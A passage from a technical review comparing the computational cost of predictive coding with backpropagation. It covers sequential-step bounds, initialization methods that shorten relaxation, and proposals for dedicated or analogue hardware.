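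By this count, predictive coding that starts from a forward pass can't be faster than backpropagation on hardware that runs both equally well, however good the software. The bound also applies to the alternating scheme of Kerjan and colleagues, which moves the error two layers per iteration but needs two sequential updates to do it, first of the even layers and then of the odd layers.

A related argument applies to the variants that relax the errors instead of the activities. Kerjan and colleagues describe work by Goemaere and colleagues that rewrites the problem this way and speeds up simulations more than 100-fold. Each activity is then its prediction plus its error, so the output depends on every error in the network, and finding how the energy changes with each of them takes a forward pass followed by a backward pass. The small chain from the previous section shows this. With an input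 of 1, both weights equal to 1 and a target of 3, a hidden error e makes the hidden activity 1 + e and the output error 2 − e. The energy is

½e² + ½(2 − e)²

and its slope at e = 0 is −2, which is the error signal that backpropagation would send to the hidden unit. The first relaxation step thus already contains a complete backpropagation, and later steps repeat it. The 100-fold gain is relative to simulations of ordinary predictive coding, and it doesn't put the method ahead of backpropagation. The method also gives up the purely local computation that makes predictive coding attractive for special hardware.

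### Ways to close the gap on a GPU

Running the layers in parallel would remove the software problem that Qi and colleagues describe. By the count above, their 15-layer network would need 45 multiplications in sequence against 29 for backpropagation, so it would take about 1.6 times as long as backpropagation instead of 8.5 times. This projection assumes that the GPU can work on 15 layers at once, which is unlikely when one large layer already keeps it busy. Pinchetti and colleagues add that current hardware and deep learning libraries do not seem to run independent calculations in parallel efficiently. A circular network has less to gain because its loop has only two to four layers.

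**Better starting activities** can bring relaxation below the floor, to fewer steps than there are layers, because the error no longer all begins at the output. Pinchetti and colleagues sort each training batch by class and keep the settled activities from the previous batch. For each example, the later layers start from the average settled activity of its class, while the early layers start from a forward pass. Given a picture of a shoe, the later layers start roughly where they settled for earlier shoes, so they already reflect the label.

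Predictive coding with a nonstandard initialization matched or beat backpropagation on small image tasks. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet scored 75.41% with this initialization, 66.72% with the usual one, and 75.82% with backpropagation. Pinchetti and colleagues report up to five times fewer sequential multiplications, and their method needed fewer than backpropagation to reach a given accuracy in most of their tests, though not on full CIFAR-10. These counts assume fully parallel layers and are not measured times.

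The class averages can't serve as starting points in Sudoku, because every puzzle has its own solution and two puzzles rarely share a useful settled state. For tasks without classes, Pinchetti and colleagues train a small memory that predicts the settled activities from the data. In image generation, this memory needed 3 relaxation steps to reach a quality that other starting points reached in 20. The recursive circular network instead starts each stage from the settled state of the one before, which shortens the free phase but not the nudged ones.

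### Dedicated hardware

The strongest case for predictive coding is on hardware other than GPUs. Conventional processors spend time and energy moving weights and activities between memory and arithmetic units. Predictive coding needs only quantities from neighbouring layers, so each part of a chip could store its own weights and update them there.

*Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (Oh, 2026) presents a design for a digital chip with one small core per neuron. Each core stores its incoming weights and has one arithmetic unit. In every round, it processes its J inputs and K returning error signals one at a time. All the cores work at once, so a round takes a number of clock cycles proportional to J + K. For dense layers of 512 neurons, that is on the order of a thousand cycles, even though each layer has 262,144 connections.

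The comparison in the title is weaker than it sounds, because Oh's baseline processes connections one at a time, while a GPU processes thousands at once. Backpropagation would also run faster on a chip with one core per neuron, because the chip could compute each layer's sums in parallel. Each round moves an error back by only one layer, so a deep network still needs many rounds for one example.

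Oh's evidence is a calculation supported by two partial tests. A Python model of the update equations learned five small functions, with the error measured on the training points. A layout for a small network passed the standard pre-manufacturing checks. Oh reports no fabricated chip, no timing against a GPU and no comparison with a network trained by backpropagation.

Scaling the design to reasoning models would be difficult. The recursive Sudoku network has only 105,000 weights but would need 58,320 cores, one for each activity. It also applies the same weights to all 81 cells of the grid. If every core kept its own weights, the chip would have to store many copies and keep them identical, which would bring back some of the communication that the design avoids.

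Other researchers are more cautious about the hardware case. Potter and Rhodes call their hardware argument structural, and they did not measure energy use, operation counts or performance on a device. They also note that Renner and colleagues ran exact backpropagation entirely on Loihi, an experimental Intel chip with many small cores, although it needed extra circuits to carry the errors and coordinate the phases. Kerjan and colleagues, citing a critical review by Zahid and colleagues, consider it unclear whether the relaxation of a predictive coding network could run efficiently on physical hardware at all.

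Salvatori and Forasassi look to analogue circuits, in which the activities would be voltages or currents that settle by themselves. A fixed loop could then run longer on harder inputs, and learning would only require comparing two settled states. The circuit's settling would replace the arithmetic for the 500 nudged steps in each update. However, they ran all their experiments on GPUs.
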